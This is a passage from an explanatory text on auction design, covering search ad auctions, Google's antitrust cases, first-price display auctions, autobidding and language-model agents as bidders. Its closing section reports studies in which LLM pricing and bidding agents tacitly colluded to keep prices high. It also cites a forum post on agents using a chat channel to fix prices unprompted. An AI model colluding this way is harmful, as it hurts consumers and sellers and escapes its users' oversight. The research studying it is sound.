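With bids of $10, $3 and $2, the airline pays $600 and the hotel $200, as in the VCG auction. Edelman and colleagues proved that an equilibrium with VCG payments always exists in their model and that no other locally envy-free equilibrium produces less revenue. In the example, if no advertiser bids above its value, revenue in these equilibria is between $800 and $1,000. *Bidding to the Top* also finds that envy-free equilibria of Google's auction maximise welfare and that their prices are never below VCG prices.

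Because real advertisers do not start out knowing one another's values, Edelman and colleagues imagined a clock auction in which the price per click rises and each advertiser's bid is the price at which it drops out. After the guide drops out at $2, the hotel stays until $3, by the same formula. The game's only equilibrium in continuous strategies again produces VCG payments. No advertiser needs to know the probability distribution of values, and none would change its plan if it learned its rivals' values.

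The clock is an idealised model of how bids settle, and whether real bids settle is an empirical question. Varian reported that envy-free equilibria described prices in Google's auctions reasonably accurately. Edelman and colleagues cite other studies that found bids and rankings fluctuating in both GSP and first-price auctions.

### Equilibria with low revenue or wasted clicks

The revenue guarantee depends on advertisers being willing to push up their rivals' prices. *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* (2011) argues that an advertiser may have good reason not to, since rivals who leave each other's prices alone can all pay less in the long run. Milgrom identified efficient equilibria that are not envy-free and in which the search engine earns nothing.

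When two advertisers compete for two positions, there can be an equilibrium in which the search engine earns nothing. If an airline bids $10 a click and a hotel bids zero, both pay nothing. The hotel could take the top position only by paying $10 a click, so neither wants to change its bid.

Other equilibria put advertisers in the wrong order. Suppose the hotel values a click at $5 and bids $5, while the airline bids only $1. The hotel gets the top position for $1 a click, and the airline gets the lower one for free. The airline gains $10 on each of 100 clicks, or $1,000. If it moved up, it would pay $5 a click and still gain $1,000, so it has no reason to change. The hotel gains $800, more than the $500 it would get from the lower position for free. Welfare is $2,000 an hour, or 80 percent of the $2,500 that the right order would produce.

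The loss cannot be much worse than this if advertisers never bid above their values. Caragiannis and co-authors proved that, under this condition, every equilibrium without randomised bids achieves at least 78 percent of maximum welfare. When advertisers know only the prior for their rivals' values, the guarantee for Bayesian equilibria is about 34 percent.

All these results assume that moving up the page multiplies every advertisement's clicks by the same factor. This assumption may be wrong if, for example, a famous brand attracts clicks anywhere on the page while an unknown firm needs the top position. *GSP with General Independent Click-Through-Rates* (2014) shows that without it, an envy-free equilibrium may not exist, so GSP is no longer guaranteed to raise at least as much revenue as VCG. Edelman and colleagues thought these differences between advertisements were small, mainly because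 the large search engines ignored them, but had no data to test this.

### Quality scores and squashing

Advertisements also differ in how often users click on them. An advertiser that bids $5 but rarely gets a click earns the search engine less than one that bids $4 and often gets one. Google therefore ranks advertisements by the bid multiplied by a quality score, which at first was the estimated chance of a click. Each advertiser pays the lowest bid that would keep its position, given its own score. Yahoo still ranked by bids alone in 2006.

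Suppose one position is for sale. Firm A bids $5 a click and users click on its advertisement 2 percent of the time, while firm B bids $4 and gets a click 4 percent of the time. Firm B wins because its bid multiplied by its click rate is higher. It would still win with any bid above $2.50, so it pays $2.50 a click. From 1,000 showings, the search engine earns $100. If it ranked by bids alone, firm A would win and pay $4 a click, but 20 clicks would earn only $80.

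The equilibrium analysis carries over with little change. Edelman and colleagues show that multiplying each bid and each value by the quality score turns Google's auction back into the simple one.

A search engine can also increase revenue by squashing the quality scores, which means raising each one to a power between 0 and 1. This reduces the differences between them. Lahaie and Pennock, who were then at Yahoo, analysed this family of rules in 2007. The table applies squashing to the two firms.

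| Power | Winner | Price per click | Revenue from 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full quality score) | Firm B | $2.50 | $100 |
| 1/2 | Firm B | $3.54 | $141 |
| 0 (bids only) | Firm A | $4.00 | $80 |

With a power of 1/2, firm B still wins but has less of an advantage, so it pays more. Myerson's auction also handicaps strong bidders to make them pay more. If the power falls below about 0.32, firm A wins, the search engine loses both clicks and money, and users see an advertisement that interests them less.

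### Platforms that chose VCG

Edelman and colleagues suggested why Google and Yahoo had kept the GSP even though VCG would spare advertisers from having to bid strategically. VCG is hard to explain to advertisers, and nobody knew how it would affect revenue. Switching could also cost the search engines money until advertisers adjusted their bids. In the example, advertisers who had settled on GSP bids of $10, $3 and $2 would pay only $700 under VCG until the hotel raised its bid to $4.

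A platform without an established auction avoids such a transition. Facebook adopted VCG early on. Its advertisements compete for space with posts from users' friends, and it is easier to judge whether an advertisement deserves the space when the bid states the advertiser's true value. Google moved to VCG in 2012 for the advertisements it places on other companies' websites, where the same bid may apply to pages with one position or several. Under VCG, bidding the true value is best on all of these pages, while the best GSP bid depends on the layout.

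VCG's prices depend on estimates of how many clicks each position gets, and wrong estimates can give advertisers a reason to bid dishonestly. Suppose the lower position gets 100 clicks but the search engine believes it gets 199. With honest bids, the airline would pay only $402 for the top position. The hotel could take that position by bidding above $10, and would pay about $408 for 200 clicks worth $800 to it. It would gain $392, instead of the $200 it gains by bidding honestly. *Non-Truthful Position Auctions Are More Robust to Misspecification* (2016) proves that with wrong estimates, the GSP has an efficient equilibrium whenever VCG does. This is an argument for the GSP on a site where click rates are hard to estimate, but the result doesn't show that advertisers will find that equilibrium.

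### Yahoo's test of the optimal reserve

Ostrovsky and Schwarz ran the main direct test of Myerson's reserve price in 2008, using Yahoo's search auctions. Schwarz worked at Yahoo's research division. Before the test, Yahoo had set the same reserve of 10 cents a click for every keyword.

Myerson's formula needs little change to apply to ad positions. If advertisers' values per click are drawn from the same regular distribution, the optimal reserve price per click is again the monopoly price, regardless of the number of advertisers or positions.

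A reserve can still matter more here than in a sale of one item, because it affects the price of every position on the page. If the search engine in the earlier example sets a reserve of $3, the guide drops out and the hotel pays $3 a click. The hotel is now willing to bid $3.50 for the top position, so the airline pays $700 instead of $600. Revenue rises from $800 to $1,000, although both remaining advertisers value a click at more than the reserve.

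To estimate the prior for each keyword, Ostrovsky and Schwarz used the number of advertisers and the average and spread of their bids. They left out the highest bid, which can be any amount above the second without changing what anybody pays. They assumed that values followed a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, looked for the one whose equilibrium bids best matched the data, and calculated the monopoly price from it.

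The monopoly price depends as much on the spread of values as on their level. If the median value is 30 cents, the monopoly price is 41 cents when the standard deviation of the logarithm of values is 1, and 23 cents when it is 0.5.

Yahoo used a weighted average of the calculated reserve price and the old one of 10 cents. With equal weights, a calculated reserve price of 41 cents would become about 25 cents. This limited lost sales if the estimates were too high.

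The experiment covered more than 460,000 keywords. About 95 percent of them received new reserves, and the rest, the control group, kept the old one. Ostrovsky and Schwarz compared how much revenue changed in each group after the new reserves were introduced.

Revenue rose substantially relative to the control group. The gains came from keywords that users searched for often and from those with a calculated reserve of at least 20 cents. They were also larger where few advertisers competed, as the theory predicts. That autumn, Yahoo's president told investors that the new reserves were probably the most important of several changes behind the growth in revenue per search.

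Yahoo's experiment is good evidence that Myerson's formula moves reserve prices in the right direction and that the revenue gains can be large. It is weaker evidence for the exact prices. Yahoo tested softened reserves against a uniform reserve of 10 cents, so the experiment does not show that the full calculated prices would have earned even more, or that a simple rule such as 20 cents for every valuable keyword would have earned less. Advertisers who bid on many keywords could also have moved money between the treated and control groups, which would make the comparison less reliable.

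The time horizon is another limit, because an advertiser may take months to move its budget to another search engine, and an advertiser that expects Yahoo to recalculate reserves from its bids has reason to bid less. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* describes a later field experiment in a different market, where reserves raised a publisher's revenue by 35 percent compared with having no reserves.

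### Google's control of its ad prices

Yahoo had to consider whether higher reserve prices would drive advertisers to Google, while Google had less reason to worry about losing advertisers. In 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly through contracts that made it the default search engine in browsers and on phones. The auction design was not part of the violation, but the court used the history of advertising prices as evidence of what the monopoly allowed Google to do.

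Slides the US Department of Justice used in the case quote Varian agreeing that a monopolist could influence an auction's outcome by changing its algorithm. Google had done this in several ways. It used squashing to raise the price a strong advertiser had to pay to stay ahead of the runner-up, and it charged more for formats with extra features, such as additional links.

Google also made the ranking partly random by swapping some advertisers whose scores were close. In an ordinary GSP, an advertiser that scores slightly higher than its rival is sure of the better position and gains nothing by bidding more. With the swaps, it could be sure of its place only by bidding well above its rival. The rival could improve its chances by bidding closer to the advertiser above, which also raised the price of the higher position. The swaps sent some clicks to less valuable advertisements, but they also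 raised bids.

Jerry Dischler, who ran Google's advertising products, testified that such adjustments had typically raised prices by about 5 percent, and perhaps 10 percent for some queries. Google rarely announced them. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) repeats the court's earlier finding that Google tried to raise prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal auction fluctuations.

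Google also changed which advertisers took part in each auction. Until 2014, an advertiser could choose to bid only on searches that matched its keyword exactly, apart from minor grammatical variants. Google then withdrew this option, which put more advertisers into each auction and raised prices. Bulow and Klemperer's theorem shows how valuable extra bidders can be to a seller, though some of these advertisers had not chosen to enter the auctions.

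Google said advertisers paid more because its advertisements had improved and brought them more business. A higher price per click does not prove market power, since Yahoo also raised prices while competing with a larger rival. The court's finding that Google could raise prices for years without fear of losing advertisers is stronger evidence. A seller that squashes scores or raises reserve prices too far loses revenue if advertisers can easily leave, but this risk restrains it much less when they have nowhere comparable to go.

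The court's remedies, set out in September 2025, left Google free to design its auctions but required it to disclose material changes publicly. Google objected that reporting every change could mean thousands of disclosures a year and might reveal trade secrets. The court therefore told the plaintiffs and a technical committee to decide which changes are material, focusing on those that Google expects to raise a typical advertiser's price by more than some threshold. The judgment lasts six years.

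The plaintiffs had also asked the court to restore exact matching and to give advertisers data on each advertisement. The court refused both, because the plaintiffs had not shown that either would increase competition. On exact matching, it also noted that more than a decade had passed and that automated bidding had reduced the need for it.

Disclosure lets advertisers adjust their bids sooner when the rules change, but its effect on prices may be modest because they still have no other search engine with as many users. A threshold also allows a series of small increases, unless the committee counts them together.

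Both sides have appealed. The antitrust enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to reverse the finding, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). If Google wins, the duty to disclose auction changes would lose its legal basis.

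Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the DOJ and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, but they disagree about how to carry out the existing order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has argued in the trial court that the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond what the judge intended.

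## First-price auctions and automated bidding in display advertising

Publishers also auction space for banner and video advertisements on news sites, weather pages and the rest of the open web. A search engine sells space on its own pages, but in display advertising several companies stand between the page and the advertiser, and more than one of them may run an auction.

### The sale of one impression

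When a reader opens an article on a newspaper's website, her browser contacts the newspaper's ad server, the software that decides which advertisement fills the space. The ad server can show a campaign the newspaper sold directly or request offers from exchanges. Each exchange sends a description of the impression (a single showing of an advertisement to one reader) to buying tools that bid for advertisers. A buying tool picks one of its clients' campaigns, estimates how likely this reader is to click or buy, and returns a bid. The exchange chooses a winner and passes an offer to the ad server, which compares it with any other offers.

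All this usually takes a fraction of a second. Google has a leading product at every step: the ad server DFP, the exchange AdX, and the buying tools AdWords and DV360. Google has said its system handles 55 million requests per second, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Google must rework digital advertising system, Virginia judge rules*.

### Why exchanges gave up the second price

Most exchanges began with second-price auctions, which work badly when the winner of one auction must then compete in another. Suppose exchange X has bids of $10 and $4 per thousand impressions, and exchange Y has bids of $6 and $5. Each runs a second-price auction and offers the newspaper the resulting price, which is $4 from X and $5 from Y. The newspaper sells through Y for $5, so the top bidder on X loses even though she truthfully bid her value of $10.

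If X charges winners their own bids, it can offer the newspaper the full $10. Its bidder will soon learn to bid less, but X still wins the sale if she bids $7. An exchange therefore gains by switching while its rivals keep the second price. Paes Leme, Sivan and Teng used competition of this kind to explain the industry's move in *Why Do Competitive Markets Converge to First-Price Auctions?*

Competition between exchanges became more direct in the mid-2010s. Ad servers had typically called exchanges one after another, in an order based on past prices, and stopped at the first acceptable offer. With header bidding, code in the page asks several exchanges for bids at once, so an exchange that submits only its second-highest bid is easily outbid.

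Buyers also had reason to distrust the second price. An exchange could raise it by inserting a false bid, as Vickrey feared, and the winner could not detect this because it sees only that it won and what it paid. Google moved AdX to a first-price auction in 2019, after most of its rivals had switched.

### Auctions in which the seller cannot profitably cheat

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) analysed which auctions give the seller no incentive to break the rules. In the model, the seller communicates with each bidder privately and may break the rules as long as no single bidder can tell. An auction is credible if the seller still does best by following the rules. The analysis covered revenue-maximising auctions in which only winners pay and bidders draw independent values from the same prior.

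The first-price auction is the only credible sealed-bid auction of this kind. The winner knows what she bid, so the seller cannot charge her more, and selling to a lower bidder would only lose money. The ascending auction is the only credible one in which honest bidding is best whatever the others do. If the seller invents a rival's bid, he may push the price past the real bidder's value and lose the sale, so when the reserve is already optimal, fake bids do not raise his revenue on average.

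An optimal auction can have any two of three properties, but not all three: sealed bids, truthfulness and credibility. Acquisition Talk's *An auction trilemma?* (2019) points out that some advertising auctions must finish in milliseconds, which leaves no time for many rounds. An exchange running such auctions has to choose between truthfulness and credibility. If the hazard rate never falls, cryptographic commitments allow an auction with all the desired incentives in two rounds, one more than a sealed auction needs.

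The first-price auction is less safe when the seller has private information about what the item is worth to her. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) gives an example with two bidders who each value the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The seller's cost of parting with it is either 0 or 0.7, and only she knows which. She should set a reserve of 1 if the cost is 0 and 2 if it is 0.7. A bidder who values the item at 2 bids 5/3 when the reserve is 1.

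Suppose the cost is 0 and one bidder has just bid 5/3. The seller can falsely tell the other bidder that the reserve is 2. Half the time he pays 2, and otherwise she still has the offer of 5/3, so she averages 1.83 instead of 1.67. Neither bidder can detect the lie. But bidders who expect it will bid less from the start, leaving the seller worse off than if she could commit to the rules.

Publishers fit this description, since only the publisher knows what else it could do with the ad space. Banchio and colleagues show that no sealed-bid auction is both optimal and credible for such a seller, but publicly announcing the reserve makes the first-price auction credible again. An ascending auction needs no announcement, because the seller would always rather go back and let the two bidders compete.

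### What the switch did to prices

Goke, Weintraub and co-authors measured the effect of switching to first-price auctions by comparing publishers that switched at different dates. The price per impression sold rose by 35 to 75 percent immediately after a switch. After the later switches, the increase faded, as revenue equivalence would predict once bidders had adjusted.

The most likely cause of the price jump is that many bidders kept bidding close to their full values. If values were uniform on [0,1] and no bidder adjusted, the average price would double with two bidders, rise by half with three and rise by a third with four. Publishers chose when to switch, so other differences between them may also have affected prices, but a temporary rise is hard to explain unless bidders were slow to learn.

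Buying tools now calculate how far to bid below an impression's value, a practice the industry calls bid shading. Suppose an impression is worth $10 to an advertiser, and the tool estimates from past auctions that a bid of $4 wins 50 percent of the time, $6 wins 70 percent and $8 wins 85 percent. The expected gains are $3.00, $2.80 and $1.70, so the tool bids $4. It needs a separate estimate of these odds for every kind of page and reader, which favours tools with data from many auctions.

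Shading can send an impression to an advertiser who doesn't value it most, though not when all bidders draw their values from the same distribution, as *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) notes. When distributions differ, first-price auctions still guarantee 63 percent of the maximum welfare, and Jin and Lu raised that guarantee to 86.5 percent for one item and independent values. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* says that even a potential loss of 13.5 percent could make a platform hesitate.

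### Software that bids towards a target

Those guarantees assume that bidders want to maximize the difference between value and payment. Many advertisers instead tell software to get as much value as possible while earning at least a target return, such as $4 of sales per dollar spent. If we divide every value by this target, the requirement becomes that the total value of the impressions bought must be at least their total cost.

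Suppose the software can buy one impression worth 1 for 0.2 and another worth 1 for 1.5. An ordinary bidder would buy only the first, since the second would lose her 0.5. The software buys both, because their total value of 2 exceeds their total cost of 1.7. In second-price auctions it can do this with a single bid multiplier, m. Bidding m times value wins exactly those impressions whose price is less than m times their value, which are the cheapest per unit of value. The software raises m until it reaches the target or runs out of impressions. In this example, any m above 1.5 wins both.

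A second-price auction then no longer gives each impression to whoever values it most. The second impression costs 1.5 because a rival values it at 1.5 and bids that amount. The rival has no cheap purchases to offset a loss, so it cannot bid more. Total welfare is 2, but the best allocation would produce 2.5.

The loss can be larger. Suppose advertiser A values one impression at 1 and nobody else wants it. A values a second impression at 0.01, while advertiser B values it at 1. If A's multiplier is above 100, A wins both and pays 1 for a total value of 1.01. The best allocation is worth 2, so nearly half the welfare is lost.

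It cannot fall below half in equilibrium. Call an impression misplaced if it does not go to the advertiser who values it most:

- Impressions that are not misplaced contribute their full value to the auction's welfare.
- For a misplaced impression, the winner pays at least the bid of the advertiser who should have won. Software with only a return target never gains by bidding below value in a second-price auction, so this price is at least the value that was lost.

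Maximum welfare is therefore at most the welfare achieved plus total payments. Total payments are no more than the welfare achieved, because every advertiser meets its target. Maximum welfare is then at most twice the welfare achieved.

*Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* studies equilibria of this kind, in which each advertiser has a multiplier of at least 1 and a return constraint. It shows that approximating the highest-welfare equilibrium to within any factor smaller than 2 is computationally hard.

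### Reserves, boosts and first-price rules

In the earlier sections, a reserve raised revenue but somewhat reduced welfare. With automated bidders it can raise both, as Balseiro and co-authors showed in 2021. Suppose the exchange can estimate values well and sets each advertiser's reserve at half the advertiser's value for the impression. A now pays 0.5 for the impression nobody else wants. That leaves A with 0.51 to spend on the other impression, which costs 1, so B gets it.

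More generally, if reserves are a share γ of values, an advertiser's surplus on an impression that rightly goes to it is at most 1 − γ of the impression's value. Advertisers can use only that surplus to pay for impressions that should have gone to others. By the same argument, welfare is at least 1/(2 − γ) of the maximum, or 67 percent when γ is one half. However, overestimating a value can leave an impression unsold, which is likely when the reserve is close to full value.

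Deng, Mao and co-authors proposed boosts in *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-Bidding World* (2021), where the exchange adds c times an advertiser's value to its bid when ranking. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. With c = 1, B's score for the disputed impression is 2. A's boost is 0.01, so A would have to pay 1.99 to win, far more than its target allows. Extending the proof above to boosts gives a guarantee of (1 + c)/(2 + c), which is 67 percent for c = 1 and 83 percent for c = 4.

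First-price auctions help only if the bidding software multiplies the value of every impression by the same number, m, to set its bids. The software then pays m for each unit of value it wins, so a required return of 1 holds m at 1. Everyone bids full value, and the advertiser who values each impression most always wins it. But software can do better for its advertiser by choosing a separate bid for each impression. A can bid a fraction of a cent for the impression nobody else wants and just over 1 for the other, which brings back the loss of nearly half.

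Deng, Mao and co-authors proved in 2024 that the exact guarantee for first-price auctions among such bidders is also half. The guarantee drops to about 46 percent if some bidders are ordinary. Ordinary bidders bid below their values, so the price of a misplaced impression may be lower than the value lost.

| Auction | Bidders | Guaranteed share of maximum welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Software with return targets | 50% |
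| Second-price, reserves at half of value | Software with return targets | 67% |
| Second-price, boosts equal to value | Software with return targets | 67% |
| First-price, one multiplier for all bids | Software with return targets | 100% |
| First-price, separate bids | Software with return targets | 50% |
| First-price | Software and ordinary bidders | About 46% |
| First-price | Ordinary bidders with independent values | 86.5% |

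These worst cases are rather artificial, since few advertisers will pay 100 times what an impression is worth to them. A cap on multipliers would rule out the extreme example, but not the one that loses a fifth of the welfare. The remedies in the table are also hard to apply, because the exchange must know what impressions are worth to advertisers to set reserves or boosts. The company best placed to know this is one that runs both the exchange and the bidding software.

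### Budgets and honest targets

An advertiser can also give the software a daily budget. Suppose the budget is $40 and the advertiser values each batch of impressions at $1. The software can buy up to 100 batches at 80 cents each in the morning and up to 100 at 40 cents each in the evening. If it bids full value, it spends the whole budget in the morning and gets 50 batches. If it bids half of value, it buys nothing in the morning and gets 100 batches in the evening. Because the day's prices aren't known in advance, the software uses a method called pacing, in which it compares its spending with a planned rate every few minutes and lowers its multiplier whenever spending is ahead of the plan.

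Pacing with a single multiplier is more predictable in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions. Conitzer, Kroer and co-authors found that first-price auctions have essentially unique equilibrium multipliers that are easy to compute, whereas second-price auctions can have several equilibria with different revenues. Budgets also make welfare harder to measure, because an advertiser may value impressions at far more than it can pay. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) uses liquid welfare, which counts each advertiser's value only up to its budget, and derives guarantees that depend on the types of bidder in the market.

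Even in an auction where truthful bidding is optimal, an advertiser may have reason to give its bidding software a false budget or target. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth proved in 2023 that an advertiser can sometimes gain by doing so in both first-price and second-price auctions. The false report changes the advertiser's bids, which affects where its rivals spend. For example, bidding less for some impressions may draw a rival with a fixed budget towards them and away from impressions the advertiser wants more.

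The first-price auction with a single multiplier is again the exception. A required return of 1 makes the software bid the advertiser's full value whatever its rivals do. A looser target would make the advertiser pay more than its value for everything it won, and a stricter one would only lose it impressions. Software that follows this rule gives up the profit from cheap impressions, so advertisers have a reason to prefer software that keeps it.

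### The case against Google

Akbarpour and Li assume that the seller wants the highest price it can get. But an exchange that also owns buying tools and an ad server may have other interests, and a first-price rule does not protect publishers if the exchange acts on them.

In April 2025 the US judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised two markets, for publishers' ad servers and for exchanges selling open-web display advertising. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* gives Google's share of the ad server market as 91 percent. She also found that Google had unlawfully tied the two products together, but rejected a claim about a third market, for advertiser networks. Search Engine Roundtable lists four auction practices that she held to be illegal ways of protecting the monopoly:

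- First Look let AdX buy an impression before rival exchanges could make a live bid. If a rival had paid $2 on average in the past, AdX could take the impression for slightly more, even if the rival would have paid $5 for this reader.
- Last Look showed AdX the best header bid before its own auction. If that bid was $3, a buyer on AdX could win at $3.01, and the rival had no chance to answer. The rival tended to win only what better-informed buyers had turned down, a form of winner's curse.
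- Dynamic Revenue Share varied Google's commission between impressions. A bid of $3.50 less 20 percent leaves the publisher $2.80 and loses to a rival's $3. With a commission of 14 percent it leaves $3.01 and wins.
- Unified Pricing Rules stopped publishers from setting a higher reserve for AdX than for other exchanges.

A common reserve isn't objectionable in itself, and it may even help with the credibility problem that Banchio and colleagues describe, because it makes it harder to set different reserves for different buyers. But it can cost the seller money when buyers differ, as the small and large firms did in the earlier example. A publisher might accept that loss for simplicity, but here the exchange made the choice for the publisher.

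Google has replied that it phased out First Look and Last Look years ago. In its published proposal to settle the matter, it offered to share AdX's live bids with rival ad servers and to drop the Unified Pricing Rules for open-web display advertising. The plaintiffs, the Justice Department and 17 states, wanted Google to sell AdX and potentially its ad server. Google argued in a court brief that the plaintiffs' lead economist had testified that no sale would be needed if conduct rules were well designed and enforced.

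Brinkema ruled on 2 September 2026 that Google did not have to sell anything, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists some of her reasons: a break-up would be complex, the plaintiffs had not secured a buyer, and AI might disrupt the market anyway.

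Google must instead connect AdX and its ad server to Prebid, an open-source standard for header bidding, and AdX must send live bids to rival ad servers. The Department of Justice (2026) adds that AdWords may not discriminate in its bidding and that Google has agreed to disclose how its auctions work. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance for six years, rather than the 15 the plaintiffs requested. Montoya welcomes these terms as a first step but objects that the judge left out DV360, Google's tool for large advertisers, and refused almost all protection against retaliation.

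The order deals directly with First Look and Last Look, since a rival exchange that can bid live on equal terms no longer has to compete against a buyer who has seen its price. Subtler advantages will be harder to police, because Google still writes the software that sets many advertisers' bids and chooses the winner, and an outsider who sees a low bid cannot easily tell favouritism from ordinary bid shading.

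Both the US and European cases may continue. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, reports that the parties had 30 days from the ruling to submit a final judgment, and Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* says the department has kept open the option to appeal. An October 2025 New York ruling lets private plaintiffs rely on the finding that the four practices were illegal, but they must still prove that the practices harmed them and by how much.

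The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising technology. Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the Commission thinks only the sale of part of Google's services would fix the conduct. Google has instead offered the Commission changes to its products.

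## Auctions with AI agents as bidders and AI answers as advertising space

The bidding software in display advertising follows a formula, whereas an agent built on a language model reads the rules, writes out its reasoning and names a bid. It can therefore misread an auction or misjudge what its user wants. Consumers can already pay for such agents. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. These agents can make purchases through the accounts a user connects.

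### Language models in laboratory auctions

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested five models in seven auction formats that economists had tested on people. In each auction, three copies of one model bid against each other, with an instruction to maximise expected profit. The table shows the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The human figures are rough because the researchers reconstructed them from published summaries.

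| Format | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent private values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 0.1% |
| Second-price, independent private values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Second-price, correlated private values | 9.3% | 10.7% | 1.4% |
| Ascending clock, correlated private values | 3.5% | 0.8% | No bids |
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 40.6% | 14.8% |

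GPT-4o, released in 2024, did somewhat worse than people in the sealed auctions with private values, and its errors were more than twice as large as theirs in the second-price auction with a common value. In second-price auctions with independent private values, people who misbid mostly bid above their values, while 81 percent of GPT-4o's misbids were below. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, does better with private values, but it still bids badly when the item is worth the same unknown amount to everyone and a bidder must allow for the winner's curse. In the clock auctions, GPT-5-mini stated the right strategy immediately but never completed the price-by-price procedure, so it placed no bids.

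In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) looked more closely at second-price auctions with values between $0 and $49. Four older models bid $2.67 below their values on average. In an ascending clock auction, where honest bidding is obviously dominant, the shortfall was about $0.50. The most common plan in the sealed auctions was to bid just under value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o stated this plan about equally often whether the winner paid the first, second or third price.

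The wording of the prompt also mattered. The average error, in either direction, fell from $3.20 to $1.29 when the prompt explained what happens after a winning and a losing bid. It rose from $3.16 to $3.93 when the prompt asked agents to think about their rivals' bids.

Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had an average error of $0.03 under the standard wording. One rewording, which described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, raised Claude Sonnet 5's average error to $8.70 but did not affect GPT-5. Many of Claude Sonnet 5's plans correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction instead of the auction described. With three bidders, that equilibrium is to bid two-thirds of value, which was about $8 too low on average.

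If every bidder makes this mistake, the bidder with the highest value still wins, but revenue falls by a third. If only one bidder makes it, that bidder can lose an auction it should win. For example, a bidder that values the item at $45 would bid $30 and lose to a rival that values it at $40 and bids the full $40.

Small models have a different weakness. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a value and a list of five or seven possible bids, each with its estimated chance of winning. The best bid maximises the chance of winning times the profit from winning, so a calculator can find it. When the researchers cut the reasoning off after 768 tokens (word fragments), the models' wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the list and cost 7 to 17 percent of the profit from the best bids. The models' arithmetic was usually right,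 but they often failed to choose an option they had already worked out was better.

Five of the models were also allowed to reason for up to 4,096 tokens, which closed 91 to 100 percent of the gap between their results without reasoning and their results with the calculator. For four of them, the extra reasoning cost about a cent or less per decision. A company that uses such an agent for bids worth several dollars should therefore let it finish reasoning before it bids.

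### Low bids and high prices without instructions to collude

A bidder that plays one auction well may still learn to bid low over many auctions. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) studied Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates how much each possible bid earns, usually picks the best, and sometimes tries another at random. In each of 1,000 runs, two such bidders, each with a value of 1 for the item, competed in a million auctions. Bids rose to the competitive level, just under 1, in second-price auctions but settled at 0.24 on average in first-price auctions.

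The payment rule explains the difference. Suppose both bidders bid 0.20 and one then tries 0.40. In a first-price auction, the winner learns that it would do better at 0.25, just above its rival, so it lowers its bid, and the two bids tend to meet again at a low level. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid does not affect its price, so it gains nothing by bidding less.

The seller can break this pattern by revealing the lowest bid that would have won. Each algorithm can then update its estimate for every possible bid, including those it did not make. After its rival moves to 0.40, an algorithm learns at once that 0.20 now earns nothing. With this feedback, bids in the simulations became highly competitive. Google began giving bidders this information when it moved to first-price auctions in 2019. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) cautions that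 the low revenue arose with specific implementations of identical Q-learning bidders.

Language models reach similar outcomes without a million rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The agents could not communicate and were told only to pursue long-run profit. The researchers tested two versions of these instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set even higher prices.

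The problem persisted with a better model. In February 2026, two GPT-5.2 agents charged an average of 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

In Fish and colleagues' first-price auctions, bidders' profits depended on a single clause in the prompt. GPT-4 bidders each made an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value when reminded that lower bids mean higher profits, but 0.6 percent when reminded that higher bids win more often. Both groups learned after every auction what bid would have been enough to win, so this feedback, which restored competition among Q-learning bidders, does not reliably do the same for language models. The experiment had only 24 runs, all with a model from 2023.

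Collusion also depends on the number and variety of agents. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* found that language models coordinated in small repeated Dutch auctions without communicating, and that competition returned as more bidders joined. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of identical, patient agents kept prices 22 percent above the competitive level with DeepSeek-R1 and 57 percent above it with a newer closed model. Differences between agents generally weakened this effect, but pairing a large model with a small one could strengthen it, with the small model following the large one's price.

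If the platform lets agents talk to each other, they may collude openly. A forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes sellers that used an optional chat channel to agree on a common asking price, though nobody had told them to collude. This happened with models from every major developer.

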